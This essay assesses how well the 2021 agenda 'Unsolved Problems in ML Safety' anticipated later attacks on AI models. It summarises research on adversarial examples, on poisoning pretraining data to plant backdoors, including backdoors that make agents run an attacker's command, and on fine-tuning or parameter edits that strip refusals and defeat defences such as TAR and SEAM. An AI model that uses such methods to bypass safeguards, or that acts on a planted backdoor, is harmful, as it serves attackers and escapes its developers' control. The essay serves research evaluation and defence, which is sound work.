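# How well the 2021 machine learning safety agenda anticipated later attacks on AI models

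## What did the 2021 agenda say about attackers?

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* is a research agenda for machine learning, the branch of computing in which programs learn from examples. Dan Hendrycks and Jacob Steinhardt of the University of California, Berkeley, Nicholas Carlini of Google and John Schulman of OpenAI wrote it and posted it on 28 September 2021. It describes twelve problems in four areas, and it discusses attackers in all four. Robustness means withstanding hazards such as very unusual events and hostile inputs, monitoring means noticing hazards, and alignment means giving systems objectives that people would endorse. Systemic safety covers the surroundings in which people run these systems, from computer security to government decisions.

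The agenda came out fourteen months before ChatGPT. Four kinds of attack became prominent afterwards: further training that removes a model's safeguards, images that bypass those safeguards, instructions hidden in what a model reads, and attacks built from many weak queries. We can compare the agenda with these attacks to check how well the four experienced researchers who wrote it judged where threats would come from.

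Five years before the agenda, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), including Steinhardt and Schulman, listed five research problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. That list dealt with accidents, which they defined as unintended and harmful behaviour arising from poor design. The 2021 agenda presents itself as a revised and expanded collection, and it has a separate section on deliberate attackers. Carlini was an obvious person to help write that section. In papers from 2018 and 2020, both cited in the agenda, Carlini and various colleagues had defeated most of the published defences they studied by using adaptive attacks, which are designed around the specifics of each defence.

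### Adversarial examples and small changes

An adversarial example is an input altered on purpose to make a model make a mistake. Much of the research uses image classifiers, which assign labels to pictures. The attacker changes the pixels too slightly for a person to notice, and the classifier returns the wrong label, often with high confidence.

Researchers needed a rule for what counts as a slight change to an image. An image is a list of numbers, and the attacker's change to those numbers is written δ. A model has small-perturbation robustness, also known as ℓp robustness, if its answer stays correct for every δ whose size is at most some fixed limit ε. Size can be measured in several ways, including the ℓ2 norm, which is ordinary straight-line distance, and the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single number. A common limit for the ℓ∞ norm is 8/255.

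A digital photograph stores each pixel as three colour values from 0 to 255. If these are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, a limit of 8/255 lets an attacker change each value by at most eight of the original steps, so a red value of 120 could become anything from 112 to 128. Hardly anyone would notice, but a picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and the attacker can change them all at once. Suppose a model's score for the right label were a weighted sum of the rescaled values, with every weight 0.01 in size. Random changes of eight steps up or down would mostly cancel out, typically shifting the score by about 0.12. An attacker who chose the direction of each change according to the sign of its weight would shift the score by about 47. Real networks are more complicated, but chosen noise still does far more damage to them than random noise of the same size.

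The definition leaves out many ways of changing an image. For example, rotating the same photograph by ten degrees changes many pixel values by far more than eight steps, so the rotated picture falls outside the limit even though a person would say it shows the same thing.

The attacker has to know something about the model to pick the right directions. An attacker with white-box access can inspect the model's internals, including its parameters (the numbers it learned in training), and can calculate how each pixel affects the answer. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and see outputs, and must learn by trial, which may take many queries. A threat model is a set of assumptions about who the attacker is, what they want, what they can see and change, and how much effort they can spend. The standard threat model in 2021 was very specific. The attacker wanted the model to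 give a wrong label, could change every pixel a little and, in the strongest tests, could see everything inside the model.

### The section on adversarial robustness

The 2021 agenda first discusses the neural networks that organisations use to detect intruders and malware. These detectors fail if intruders or malware authors can adapt their behaviour enough to evade them. The agenda acknowledges that defenders are struggling to keep up, and a later section says that attackers of machine learning systems have a large advantage over defenders.

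*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* first advises researchers not to concentrate too heavily on any one simplified problem. According to the paper, most research studied the small-perturbation problem. The paper accepts that simplifying a problem helps a field make progress, but it suggests two ways to broaden the work.

The 2021 agenda proposes, among other things, studying attacks that a person can see. A malware author doesn't need to keep a program similar to a harmless one, because the attack succeeds if the detector lets it through. Similarly, someone who wants to upload a protected image past a copyright filter can rotate or distort it in ways the filter's designers never considered, and has no reason to change each colour value by at most eight steps.

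The agenda's other suggestion is to study attacks whose specification the defender does not know beforehand. In an ordinary experiment, the defender trains the model against the same type of attack used in the test, but defenders outside a laboratory do not know the type in advance. Hendrycks and Steinhardt had a stake in this suggestion, since they had already begun a research programme on unforeseen attacks with a 2019 paper.

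Many effective attacks assume a white-box attacker, but "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" points out that a black-box attacker is sometimes the more realistic assumption. According to the paper, if a developer keeps a model private and only lets people query it, it may be practical to defend the model against attackers who can make few queries or none. An attacker who can't query the target prepares an adversarial example on a different model and hopes that it also works on the target. For attackers with a limited number of queries, the paper cites work by Carlini, Steven Chen and David Wagner on "stateful" detection, in which the defender records past queries and looks for a series that resembles a search for a weakness.

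*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* names two assumptions about defenders that researchers had seldom explored. The first is that real systems often have several sensors. An attacker who fools one of a self-driving car's cameras, for example, may leave an inconsistency that the others expose. The second is that real systems could adapt. Most defences of the time stayed fixed after deployment, and the paper suggests developing defences that change during use as the attacker changes.

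The rest of the section mostly lists technical work, including more and better training data, sturdier network designs, improved training methods, and certification, which is a mathematical guarantee that no change to the input within a given limit can alter the model's answer. "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" also suggests combining this research with the study of rare events, because a system built to withstand the strongest attacks may also cope better with extreme events that happen by chance.

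The systems in these examples are an intruder detector, a malware scanner, a copyright filter and a car's cameras, all of which perceive or classify. The attacker is an outsider who feeds the system a doctored input and benefits from the wrong answer.

### Language models and misuse

A large language model learns from an enormous body of text to continue whatever text a user supplies. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, was the best-known example when the agenda was written. Because such a model can produce almost any kind of text, including harmful text, developers later added safeguards, either by training the model to refuse certain requests or by using separate filters on its inputs and outputs. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its safeguards should prevent.

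Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. Developers use it to fit a model to a task, and much safety training is fine-tuning. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, run the model and change it, including by fine-tuning. If a model stays on the developer's servers, outsiders can do only what the developer's service allows. An agent is a model that uses tools to take actions such as browsing, sending email or running code.

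Most of the passages in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* that are relevant to such models are outside the section on adversarial robustness. In the section on monitoring, the paper recommends better anomaly detectors, which flag inputs or behaviour unlike anything a system has encountered before, to catch malicious use as well as accidents. It predicts that malicious users will try novel strategies, so a list of known misuses would not be enough.

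Under monitoring, "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" also covers attackers who tamper with a model before it is finished. A backdoor is a hidden flaw, planted during training, that leaves a model behaving normally until a trigger chosen by the attacker appears. Developers were training models on text, code and images from the open internet, and the authors warn that anyone can post poisoned material on sites such as Flickr, GitHub or Twitter for a future model to absorb. They add that an attacker may also write a backdoor directly into a model's parameters. Because many products were starting to depend on a few large upstream models, a backdoor in one could spread widely. As a remedy, they propose contests where some researchers plant backdoors and others try to find them.

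*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* comes closest to the later idea of a jailbreak in a passage on capabilities that developers do not know their models have. GPT-3 had learned arithmetic without explicit training in it, and users of another model, which combined images and text, found after its release that adding a certain phrase to a request markedly improved the pictures. From such cases, the paper concludes that future models may, "when prompted carefully, make the synthesis of harmful or illegal content seamless", including bomb-making instructions. It recommends continually updated tests for dangerous abilities, including executing malicious code that a user supplies. It says developers should prevent or remove any such ability they find, and mentions methods for keeping a model from acquiring it in training or later adaptation and for making a model forget it. The paper also cautions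 that developers may find it hard to tell whether an ability is truly gone or "merely obfuscated or just removed partially".

In the alignment section of *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, the adversary may be another network instead of a person. If a developer trains one network to score how good an outcome is and a second to earn high scores, training rewards the second for exploiting errors in the first, much as an attacker looks for adversarial examples. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* therefore calls for scoring models that can withstand this pressure, and for regular tests of them for loopholes. Hendrycks, in comments on the paper for the *Alignment Newsletter*, a digest of safety research, gave this as the reason adversarial robustness matters for the largest risks. The same comments list "malicious users who may misalign a model" among the things that anomaly detection should catch.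 That brief phrase suggests a user who changes how a model tends to behave, whereas the attacker in the robustness section only fools it.

The last group of passages concerns computer security. "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" notes that machine learning systems run on ordinary software, so an intruder who exploits a flaw in it could take control of an autonomous system without touching the model's inputs. The paper adds that some models may be private or "unsuitable for proliferation" and will need secure computers. Hendrycks made the point far more strongly in the newsletter, where he drew a comparison with the spread of nuclear weapons.

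*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* also considers attackers who use a model as a tool. It says that hacking takes specialised skill, but that the barrier to entry might fall sharply if someone could fine-tune the best models for it. It calls the severity of this risk speculative, while noting that neural networks were rapidly gaining the ability to write code and interact with the outside world. In response, it proposes research on defensive models that detect intruders, find vulnerabilities and patch insecure code.

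### How the authors rated the problems

In an appendix, the 2021 agenda rates its twelve problems from one to three dots on importance, neglectedness and tractability. Five of them have most to do with attackers. The agenda uses "hidden model functionality" to cover backdoors and unexpected capabilities, and "proxy gaming" to mean exploiting a flawed scoring model.

| Problem | Importance | Neglectedness | Tractability |
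|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial robustness | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Anomaly detection | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Hidden model functionality | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Proxy gaming | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| ML for cybersecurity | 2 | 3 | 3 |

The agenda uses dots to rate twelve problems on importance, neglectedness and tractability. Two dots for importance mean that progress directly reduces risks from potential permanent catastrophes, and three mean that those catastrophes are also more plausible. One dot for neglectedness means that the topic is among the ten most researched at leading conferences. Two dots for tractability mean that progress is expected to be reliable and continual, and three mean that a large effort would find easy gains. Adversarial robustness is the only problem with a single dot for neglectedness, so a newcomer who went by that rating alone would have chosen a different problem.

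*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* describes its table of safety problems as a rough sketch and notes that even a widely studied problem may have neglected parts. Its example is adversarial robustness, which gets more attention than other safety problems, although "robustness to unforeseen adversaries is fairly neglected".

Another table in the appendix matches problems to the types of hazard that progress on them would help with. It lists adversarial robustness as helping with adversaries, deception, and "known unknowns", which are hazards that people have identified but do not fully understand. It lists anomaly detection and cybersecurity, but not adversarial robustness, as helping with "unknown unknowns", which nobody has identified. This is a little at odds with the call to prepare for attacks that no one has specified. However, "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" also notes that future adversaries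 could create novel events, so work on rare events could improve adversarial robustness.

### Which version counts

The authors revised the paper four times, in October and December 2021 and in April and June 2022. In autumn 2021 they called the fourth area "External Safety" and described it as dealing with risks to how people handle machine learning systems. By the final revision, of 16 June 2022, they had renamed it "Systemic Safety". They also changed the description of Alignment, from steering systems to reducing the hazards inherent in a model. Hendrycks refers readers to the ratings in newsletter comments that still use the name "External Safety", so the ratings were not a late addition.

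A shorter account appeared on the blog of Berkeley's AI research laboratory a day after the first version of the paper, and the website AIhub reprinted it in October. This summary, *Unsolved ML safety problems* (Hendrycks, 2021), covers robustness, monitoring and alignment but leaves out the fourth area, so it doesn't mention fine-tuning for hacking or models that need secure computers. It also gives a narrower impression of the work on attackers. Hendrycks writes that the paper focuses on small perturbations but "also" suggests more realistic settings, with visible changes or attacks of unknown specification, whereas the paper itself puts the call for broader definitions first.

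Hendrycks had started gathering ideas for the 2021 agenda five years earlier, and thought that a version written in autumn 2020 would have been "far more confused", because it took about a year after GPT-3 to get reoriented. The agenda was written for machine learning researchers at large, most of whom worked on text and vision, and it avoided talk of human extinction so as not to put them off. In a later series of essays, *Pragmatic AI Safety*, Hendrycks and a co-author stated outright that "future threat models will be broader than today's adversarial threat models".

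The June 2022 wording is the fairest to score. Hendrycks and his coauthors let it stand, and it gives them almost nine months of extra hindsight while still predating ChatGPT, which OpenAI released that November. The blog summary and Hendrycks's later remarks can help settle what a passage meant, but they are not grounds for crediting the paper with a threat it doesn't mention. The paper does not claim to be complete. Its appendix closes by saying that "no individual knows what lies ahead" and that safety research will have to adapt beyond the document.

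## How can an agenda be scored on threats it did not name?

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* is hard to mark right or wrong because Hendrycks and his coauthors did not write it as a forecast. A section on decision-making describes forecasters who assign probabilities to events in the next few months or years and are scored for accuracy, but the paper assigns no probabilities to attacks. Its ratings of importance, neglectedness and tractability are advice about where research would do the most good. The closest it comes to a date is a remark that some safety problems may get harder "in this decade".

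The 2021 agenda describes itself as a "non-exhaustive list", so an omission is not a prediction that a threat would stay unimportant. The omission may reflect a decision to leave the threat to specialists in computer security. Still, the agenda asked readers to spend years on problems that were expected to get worse as models improved, so it is fair to ask whether a researcher who took the advice would have been ready for the attacks that came.

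### Generous readings and hindsight

A sympathetic reader can match some phrase in the agenda to almost any later attack. For example, the agenda calls for research on attacks "whose specifications are not known beforehand", which describes every attack that researchers discovered later. No future event could have contradicted that phrase, so it earns no credit as a prediction, though it may be sensible advice.

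Knowing what happened also changes how people read an old text. Once people learn an outcome, they overestimate how predictable it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff reported the classic experiments in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003). Students at two Israeli universities read roughly 150-word descriptions of events they were unlikely to know, such as a war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Some students read only the description. Others also read a final sentence giving an outcome, which Fischhoff varied between groups: a British victory, a Gurkha victory or one of two kinds of stalemate. All the students then estimated how likely each of the four outcomes had been.

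Fischhoff compared students who had read the outcome of an event with students who did not know it. In all 24 comparisons, which used four events, those who had read the outcome rated it more likely, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. The largest difference was for a British victory, which got an average probability of 57.2% from students who had read that the British won and 33.8% from those who did not know the outcome.

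Asking students to ignore the outcome barely helped. In a second experiment, 80 students tried to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, and the average rise was still 9.2 points. In a third, students guessed the answers of other people who did not know the outcome, and were off by 8.7 points in the same direction. This third task is close to judging what four researchers could have foreseen in 2021.

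Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed to matter. Fischhoff's students rated the relevance of each fact on a seven-point scale. Students who knew no outcome gave 4.28 to the fact that the British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses", while those who read of a British victory gave it 5.78 and those who read of a Gurkha victory gave it 4.11. A passing remark about fine-tuning in a 2021 paper may likewise seem more important to someone who knows that fine-tuning later became a threat.

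Attempts to repeat the work have had mixed results. The research-training network FORRT, in its entry on *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, lists two failures and one success, a 2021 study in which Chen and colleagues tested 890 people and found an average difference of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, tested 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference, although pooling all their comparisons gave a small effect of 0.12. The bias may be weaker in this kind of task than the 1975 figures suggest, but Fischhoff's retrospective, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), reports that researchers have found it in a wide variety of settings. It also reports that helping people to reconstruct an earlier point of view might reduce the bias, but that warning them about it has no discernible effect, so a scorer needs fixed rules more than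 an intention to be fair.

### Five parts and four grades

Both errors are easier to catch when a threat model is split into five parts: the attacker's identity, goal, access, permitted actions and budget. Identity means the attacker's position, such as outsider, paying customer or owner of the computer that runs the model. Access means the parts of the system the attacker can see or reach, and permitted actions are what the attacker can do to them. The budget may be in money, time, queries or examples.

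The scorer first writes down the five parts of the later attack, as described by the researchers who demonstrated it, and only then searches the agenda for passages that supply them. A passage supplies a part if its wording rules something out. For example, "limited-query attacks" supplies a budget because it rules out an attacker with unlimited queries. The phrase about unknown specifications supplies nothing, since it is compatible with any attacker and any action.

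The number of parts then determines the grade, and the agenda receives the highest grade it qualifies for. A "passage" here means one subsection of the agenda that describes one attacker.

| Grade | Parts supplied | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Named | Four or five in one passage, including the permitted actions | The agenda states the threat |
| Covered | Two or three in one passage, including the permitted actions | Its general advice includes the threat |
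| Adjacent | Two or more, but scattered or without the permitted actions | It has the elements but not the threat |
| Absent | One or none | It has neither |

The scoring treats permitted actions specially because defenders have to build against what an attacker does. A shopkeeper who knows only that a thief is poor and wants jewellery can't tell whether to strengthen the door or the window. The cut-offs are conventions, and a stricter scorer could require all five parts for the top grade, but applying the same cut-offs to every threat keeps the standard consistent.

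A grade reflects how much of a threat the agenda described, but even a full description can be wrong. A separate check therefore looks for stated assumptions that later evidence contradicted. For example, if an agenda described an attack in detail but stated that only a government could afford it, and a student then carried it out on a laptop, the agenda would keep its grade of "named" but fail the check.

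### A worked example: poisoned training data

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* did describe the threat of poisoned web data. In its subsection on backdoors, the adversary needs to upload only "a few carefully crafted" images, code snippets or sentences. The paper singles out backdoors that lead an agent or a language model into "a coherent and destructive sequence of actions".

| Part | What the subsection supplies |
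|---|---|
| Identity | Someone who posts on public platforms |
| Goal | A backdoor that the attacker can trigger later |
| Access | Training data that developers collect from those platforms |
| Permitted actions | Uploading images, code or sentences |
| Budget | "A few" items |

All five parts describe the same attacker and appear in one subsection, so the grade is "named". Checking the assumptions takes longer, and most of the later evidence concerns the budget.

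Researchers used to measure the amount of poisoned data an attacker could plant as a percentage of the training data. In a 2024 experiment, for example, Zhang and colleagues gave the attacker 0.1%. On that assumption large models looked fairly safe, because developers train them on more text, and an attacker could not plausibly plant 0.1% of an enormous collection. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. Carlini, by then at Anthropic, was a senior adviser.

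The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Larger models received more text, usually about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the text to create a backdoor that would make a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. They measured the gibberish by its perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack.

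The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. The 250 documents held about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the standard training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. If the attacker had needed 0.1% of the largest model's 260 billion training tokens, the attack would have required about 155,000 documents of the same length.

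The result favours the agenda's wording, because "a few" is a count, though a vague one, and for this attack a count turned out to be a better measure than a percentage. Anthropic limits the finding to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the gibberish backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. A different backdoor, which switched the model's language, slowly weakened when they trained the model further on clean text.

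Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether backdoors planted during pretraining survive later clean training in agents that run commands on a user's computer. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, with poison making up 0.1% of the data in the main experiments, and then trained every model to act as an agent using clean data. They ran each test prompt 32 times and counted a success if the agent issued the attacker's command at least once. With a trigger that can occur in ordinary use, the attack succeeded on 13.1% of prompts for the smallest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest. With an unusual trigger that the attacker had to plant, it succeeded on only 10.5% for the largest model. Without a trigger, the command appeared in at most 0.06% of samples.

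That result strongly supports the agenda's remark about destructive actions. It is weaker evidence that a small amount of poison is enough, since 0.1% of 100 billion tokens is more than 200 times the amount of poison in the 250 documents. But the largest model still issued the command on some prompts when the poison was reduced to 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens.

The budget also depends on the goal. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, studied poison that makes a model worse in general, with no trigger. They found that the damage roughly followed Δ ≈ Cεᵃ, where ε is the poisoned share of the training text, Δ is the relative rise in perplexity on clean text, and C and a are fitted values that varied with model size and training length. Under this formula, damage grows gradually with the share of poison, with no threshold like 250 documents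 at which the attack begins to work. An attacker who wants to spoil a whole model therefore needs a different budget from one who wants a single hidden response, so the score treats goal and budget separately.

Uploaded text also may not reach a model. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) used stored copies of web pages to estimate how often text planted in comment sections would reach a training collection. Of 181,857 pages, 3.4% had comments. When they replaced those comments with their own text, 71.9% of it survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of what remained passed the filters that developers use. Multiplying these figures gives a chance of about 0.13% per page. Graf and colleagues conclude that an attacker would have to try between 100,000 and a million pages to land 250 documents, which they consider feasible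 with automated posting. That is far more than "a few" uploads. Other routes may be more efficient. Carlini and others estimated in 2023 that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text.

Graf and colleagues also trained models on planted text that favoured one company over a rival. Further training on clean data removed more of the effect in larger models. A model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of it, while one with 709 million kept less than 15%. Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend with size, but they studied a different goal and used a different measure, so it remains unclear whether size alone makes models easier to poison.

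The agenda passes the check on assumptions, with one reservation. "A few" is a reasonable description of how many documents have to reach the training data, but an attacker may well need to upload more than a few to get them there.

A strict scorer could still lower the grade. The agenda describes the attacker only as "an adversary", which says little about identity, and "a few" is an imprecise budget. Without credit for those two parts, the warning would have three and be graded "covered". A critic could also object that the evidence comes from experiments, not attacks on products in use, and that Carlini helped produce two of the studies supporting a warning he co-wrote.

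The harder objection is that in this passage Hendrycks and his coauthors were extending recent results to future models, which is easier than anticipating an attack that nobody has tried. For images, code and sentences, they cite attacks that researchers had already demonstrated, including one on image models that Carlini and Andreas Terzis published in 2021.

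## Did the agenda foresee fine-tuning that removes safeguards?

In harmful fine-tuning, an attacker takes a finished model that its developer trained to refuse certain requests, and trains it further until it stops refusing. Poisoning happens earlier, before the developer has finished the model.

An attacker with an open-weight model has everything needed to remove its safeguards by fine-tuning. Some companies also sell fine-tuning of their private models. The customer uploads examples, and the company trains a copy of the model on them and lets the customer use it. This lets the customer choose the data that changes the model's parameters without ever seeing the parameters themselves.

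The attackers in the robustness section of *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, by contrast, change only the input.

### Why an owner would break a model

For the classifiers of 2021, it was sensible to assume that anyone able to retrain a model wanted it to work. A company could retrain its malware scanner to let every virus through, but that would only expose its own computers to infection. A driver has just as little reason to disable their own car's cameras. The people who wanted these systems to fail were outsiders who could not retrain them.

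The person running a language model may be the person its safeguards are meant to stop. A model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, the first and longest stage of its training, including knowledge that could help someone do harm. Safety training leaves this knowledge in place, so removing the refusals makes the model more useful for that person's purposes.

### The 2023 experiments

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, measured how little training it takes to remove a model's safeguards. They used Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open-weight model from Meta, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a private model that OpenAI's customers could fine-tune. To test the results, they collected 330 harmful requests in 11 categories from the two companies' lists of prohibited uses. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness.

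Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples for less than $0.20, and it then complied with nearly any harmful request, including requests unlike the examples. Developers had used thousands or even millions of examples to train the safeguards. Qi and colleagues also broke the safeguards of both GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat with ten examples that contained nothing openly harmful, so a company that screens its customers' training data could miss the attack.

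Safety training is easy to lose partly because fine-tuning optimises only for the supplied examples. Given requests uᵢ and answers aᵢ, it changes the model's parameters θ by an amount Δθ that minimises −Σ log p(aᵢ | uᵢ; θ + Δθ), which makes those answers as likely as possible. If none of the answers is a refusal, the objective does not reward the model for continuing to refuse, and the change in θ can remove that behaviour.

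Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning the models on common datasets, with no harmful intent, also made them less safe, though to a lesser degree. They suggest that the models may forget some of their safety training, or that training for helpfulness conflicts with training for harmlessness. A school that fine-tunes a chatbot for its pupils could weaken the safeguards without noticing.

A company that offers fine-tuning can try to inspect the training data, but *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (Akram, Yenugu and colleagues, 2026) explains why this gives incomplete protection. Filters miss disguised harmful examples, privacy rules or contracts may forbid a full inspection, and the fine-tuned model can still do the customer's stated task well, which hides the damage. The paper also proposes a defence, but it was tested on ten prompts with a single run per configuration, which is too little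 to tell whether it works.

Once a model is open, nobody inspects what people do with it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. A developer who discovers a problem with an open model can't withdraw it as they could a private one, because copies stay in circulation. The paper concludes that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, and that defenders can only hope to make the work laborious.

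### Do newer models and defences hold up?

GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 are old models, and researchers have since proposed dozens of defences. These were hard to compare because each team chose its own attacks and measures. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Five of them were versions of one Llama model that other researchers had hardened against attack. The attacker in these tests has white-box access and can change anything in the model.

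Hossain and colleagues measured harm with StrongREJECT, which scores an answer from 0 to 1 according to how far it complies with a harmful request and how specific and convincing it is. To limit lost ability, they counted only tampered models that kept at least 90% of their original score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning.

An attack on an image classifier succeeds if the label is wrong, but a language model that agrees to every request may be too damaged to give useful help. When the researchers removed the limit and searched only for the highest harm score, Qwen3-8B's result on MMLU-Pro fell from 59% to 18%.

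Even with the limit in place, each of the 21 models had at least one attack that raised its harm score above 0.74. The undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached scores between 0.86 and 0.90. Mistral-7B-Instruct already scored 0.64 before tampering, so tampering does not explain the full score in every case. Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.85 after malicious attacks and 0.35 after fine-tuning on harmless data.

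Larger models resisted no better in a few early tests. Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version under the same attack. Qwen3-32B reached 0.86, compared with 0.81 for Qwen3-8B.

The team also rebuilt seven published defences and applied each to three models. Some defences helped against a deliberately weakened attack, but none withstood the attacks at full strength. Booster cut the harm score of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07 after the researchers had tuned the defence for the weakened attack.

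StrongREJECT grades the text of an answer without testing whether the advice would work. A score of 0.9 from a small model shows that it no longer refuses, but doesn't mean the model is dangerous.

### What TAR and SEAM try to do

TAR and SEAM are defences designed specifically to survive fine-tuning. TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance) simulates harmful fine-tuning during training and adjusts the model's parameters so that it still refuses after the simulated attack.

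SEAM is designed to make a model much less useful if an attacker fine-tunes it to remove its safeguards. Training moves the parameters in whichever direction reduces the model's error fastest. SEAM pushes the direction for harmful answers to be opposite to the direction for ordinary answers. An attacker who trains the model to stop refusing harmful requests should therefore also make it worse at ordinary ones.

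In May 2026, *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav) tested both defences with attacks that involve no fine-tuning. The more effective attack edits the downloaded parameters directly to suppress refusals. The table gives the share of harmful requests, from three standard sets, that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered harmfully before and after that edit.

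| Test set | No added defence | SEAM | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 13% → 85% | 2% → 73% | 5% → 26% |
| AdvBench | 5% → 97% | 0% → 96% | 4% → 62% |
| HarmBench | 7% → 97% | 1% → 93% | 29% → 33% |

SEAM gave almost no protection on two of the three sets. TAR did better, but its figures need care. Kuo and colleagues counted a success if any of many variants of the edit worked on a request, which overstates how often a single attempt works. Another table in the paper gives TAR 68% on AdvBench and 77% on HarmBench, though it should cover the same search.

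TAR also makes the model less capable in general. The model's score on MMLU, an older test of general knowledge, was 68.0% without a defence, 63.0% with SEAM and 47.4% with TAR. Hossain and colleagues found a similar loss in a different TAR model, which scored about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model. Some of that gap came from answers in the wrong format. Part of TAR's apparent resistance may therefore come from the model being worse at answering any question.

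TAR reduced the success of fine-tuning, the attack it was built for, from 76.6% to 50.4% on BeaverTails. But both defences assume that an attacker has to teach the model something harmful. Kuo and colleagues argue that the model has already learned it in pretraining, and that a defence that leaves this knowledge in place remains vulnerable to other ways of bypassing refusals. They also trained models to resist their own parameter edit, which made the edit succeed less often but did not stop it completely.

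### Taking the knowledge out

A model that never learned dangerous information doesn't need a safeguard to withhold it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on text filtered to remove material related to biological threats. The stricter filter dropped any document that contained at least two terms from a long list, or 8.4% of the pretraining documents.

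O'Brien and colleagues tested the models for dangerous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of fairly harmless multiple-choice questions that serve as a proxy for it. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46%, so the team used versions of the set that are harder to guess.

The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on text about the missing subject, as an attacker might. The models resisted for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, where a step is one adjustment of the parameters. That was more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after pretraining lasted. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities, and fine-tuning on harmless text did not bring the knowledge back. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that the best methods for making a trained model forget withstand several hundred steps of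 fine-tuning when outside teams test them.

This is the most encouraging result for defenders, but 10,000 steps is not many. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can run 100 steps can run a few thousand more at little extra cost. They think the main obstacle will be getting good training data, since building the WMDP questions and datasets cost more than $200,000.

Filtering also does not stop a model from using information that the user supplies. The filtered models could answer questions about a biology abstract when it was in the prompt. Filtering does not seem to work for tendencies such as toxicity, which do not depend on a small body of precise facts. Nobody knows yet how well the result for 6.9-billion-parameter models holds for much larger ones.

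OpenAI had less success with a milder version. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, report that the company roughly halved several biology datasets when it trained its open-weight model gpt-oss. The model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a private OpenAI model of similar general ability that had the full data. This suggests that a light filter achieves little, but it does not contradict *Deep Ignorance*, because halving a dataset is very different from removing it.

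In October 2026, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues raised a more serious challenge in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, which revisited the *Deep Ignorance* models. They argue that measuring how much information a model contains at release can't guarantee that an attacker will need a long time to teach it more. The same model can be written with different parameters, and because training acts on the parameters, two versions that give identical answers to every question may still learn at different speeds. They also construct a mathematical example that contains no information about a task and learns it in one step.

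In their experiments, the filtered model's advantage over the unfiltered one disappeared or reversed when they changed how the parameters were written. They conclude that filtering may add little or no resistance. I am more cautious, because they ran each comparison only three times and stopped after a few hundred steps, compared with 10,000 in the original work. Still, the original figure now appears to measure resistance to only one form of attack.

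### Testing the worst case before release

No known safeguard reliably survives fine-tuning, so a developer can instead ask how much harm the model could do without one. OpenAI did this before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out two questions. The first is whether an attacker could fine-tune the larger model to a "High" level of capability in biology and chemistry or in hacking. In biology, "High" means the model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. The second is whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

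Wallace and colleagues imagined a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not build such a model from scratch. This attacker might want only to switch off the model's refusals, or might also want to make it better at something dangerous.

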